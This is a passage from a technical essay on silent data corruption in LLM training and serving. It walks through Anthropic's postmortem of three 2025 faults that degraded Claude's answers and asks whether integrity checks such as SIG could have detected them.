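A defective processor can produce a wrong result from correct weights and instructions. If it multiplies 3 by 4 and gets 13, the stored numbers are still 3 and 4, so every checksum of them matches. Engineers call this silent data corruption when nothing reports the error. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) attributes most cases to hidden hardware defects that cause errors only under certain conditions or after enough wear. The paper examines the effects on real machines that an operator's monitoring system had flagged as unhealthy.

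During training, one wrong calculation can do lasting harm because the result is used to update the weights. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026) injected intermittent errors while training language models with up to 1.3 billion weights. Some errors spread NaN values through the calculation. Others caused brief jumps in the loss or gradient size, or left the weights permanently different from those of an undisturbed run. They used these signs to build a detector that flags suspicious updates, and found that repeating the latest training step limited the damage.

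Like SIG, this detector looks for abnormal behaviour without identifying which part of the hardware failed. But corruption is easier to detect during training, because the program has the correct answers, computes the gradient anyway, and can compare each step with the one before. A deployed model receives an unrelated input each time and has no correct answer to check its output against.

In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied errors in the forward pass, the part of training in which the model computes its answer. Errors did the most lasting harm in the calculations that determine how strongly each word draws on the others. Their method protects these calculations by repeating them, and monitors or adjusts other parts of the forward pass. On two language models with about a billion weights or fewer, this kept training close to an error-free run and added 1.65% to 6.76% to the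 running time.

Both studies introduced errors on purpose, so they show what silent errors can do but not how often they happen. They also concern errors during training, and SIG cannot detect the resulting damage afterwards because its bounds come from the finished model.

SIG could in principle detect a processor that miscalculates while a model is in service, if the error makes the features much larger or smaller. A modest error in one multiplication would usually change the total too little to detect. Freivalds' test suits this problem better because it checks the arithmetic directly, although a defective processor could also miscalculate the test.

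### Three faults in Anthropic's service

In August and early September 2025, users of Claude, Anthropic's family of language models, complained that its answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the most detailed public account of degraded answers in a large service, traces the complaints to three overlapping faults in the software and servers that run the models. The account describes no attack, hardware defect or change to the weights.

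| Fault | Start | Models affected | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | Fix released on 4 September, on all platforms by 18 September |
| Unlikely words received high probabilities | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 28 August for Opus, 2 September for Sonnet |
| A compiler fault disrupted the choice of words | 25 or 26 August | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | 4 September for Haiku, 12 September for Opus |

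The routing fault sent some short requests to servers set up for very long texts. At first it affected about 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August made the problem much worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of those requests. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Some had many, because the system tended to send a user's follow-up messages to the same server. On Amazon's platform, the fault peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and on Google's it affected less than 0.0004% of requests.

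The second fault came from a wrong setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to a token (a word or part of a word) that rarely belongs in the context. Some users who asked a question in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the answer, and some generated code contained obvious syntax errors. Anthropic does not report what share of requests this fault or the compiler fault affected. On his blog, Willison (2025) notes an earlier report of 56.5 hours of trouble with Opus 4 and 4.1, probably from the same wrong setting.

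The history of the compiler fault goes back to December 2024, when Anthropic's engineers found that the TPU version sometimes dropped the most probable token. Two parts of the program calculated at different precisions, 16 bits and 32 bits, so they could rank different tokens highest. The engineers added a workaround. In August 2025, they rewrote the code to fix the precision problem and removed the workaround, which they thought was no longer needed.

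But the workaround had also been hiding a fault in a fast, approximate operation for finding the most probable tokens. For certain model configurations and numbers of simultaneous requests, the compiled operation sometimes gave completely wrong results. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic replaced the operation with a slightly less efficient exact one.

Anthropic took time to establish which models the compiler fault had affected. Its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), did not list Opus 3 as affected until 12 September. The engineers could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4 but removed the change there as a precaution.

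### Why the evaluations missed them

Anthropic normally tests changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and releases them to a small group first. These tests didn't detect the problems users were describing. One reason is that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a wrong token may not affect the final answer that a benchmark scores. The evaluations were also noisy, which made it hard to tell a small decline from random variation.

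User reports revealed the faults. The first complaints, in early August, looked like the usual variation in feedback, but they persisted and grew in number, so Anthropic opened an investigation in late August. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but the engineers didn't at first connect the rise with that day's change in load distribution. The three faults produced different symptoms on different platforms, and privacy rules limited which conversations the engineers could read.

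Anthropic has since developed evaluations that better distinguish working from broken versions of the software, and plans to run quality evaluations continuously on the live service. It has also added tests for unexpected characters and still asks users for reports.

### What a check on internal values could have seen

Anthropic doesn't discuss checks like SIG, so we can only infer whether one would have caught these faults. A checksum would not have caught them, because the servers were running the programs and settings that the engineers had installed, and those already contained the errors.

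SIG would almost certainly have missed the compiler fault, because its score depends on the features and the original probabilities, which are both correct. The damage happens later, when the program chooses a word. Suppose a model gives the next word a probability of 0.90 for "blue", 0.06 for "grey" and 0.04 for "clear". If the program then loses "blue", it picks "grey" 60% of the time and "clear" 40%.

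A simpler check could cover that step. When a user sets the program to always pick the most probable token, a single comparison shows whether it did. When the program chooses at random, operators could compare how often it picks the top token with how often it should, given the probabilities. In the example, "blue" should appear about 90 times in 100, and the fault would reduce that to zero.

The fault that produced stray Thai and Chinese characters changed the token probabilities, but SIG's score doesn't depend on which token those probabilities favour, so it would probably have stayed normal if the features did. A record of which features usually accompany each token might have shown the mismatch, but it would have needed much more memory. Anthropic's new tests for unexpected characters can catch this symptom with far fewer resources.

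The routing fault is harder to judge because Anthropic doesn't explain how the long-text configuration made the answers worse. If the configuration changed the features noticeably, a comparison with records from the ordinary servers might have revealed the fault. But a defender would probably record separate bounds for each type of server, so a misrouted request could look normal for the server that received it. It would be more direct to check whether each request's length matches the type of server handling it.

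A better score would still leave two practical problems. First, operators who record new bounds after every software update may record a faulty version as normal. To catch this, they would need to compare the internal values of the old and new versions on the same inputs. Second, the compiler fault came and went depending on which operations ran before and after it and whether debugging tools were on. A check like SIG adds its own operations, so installing it could have hidden the fault or made it appear somewhere else.

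### Field tests of SIG

SIG appears to have no published deployment or independent field test, so the evidence that it detects corruption still comes from the team that designed it.

The most direct next test would be to repeat Chen and colleagues' Rowhammer experiment on DDR4 memory, this time with BitShield switched on. Another team could do this with the code linked from *Artifact for “BitShield”*. A trial on a live service would measure how many false alarms SIG raises on inputs from real users.
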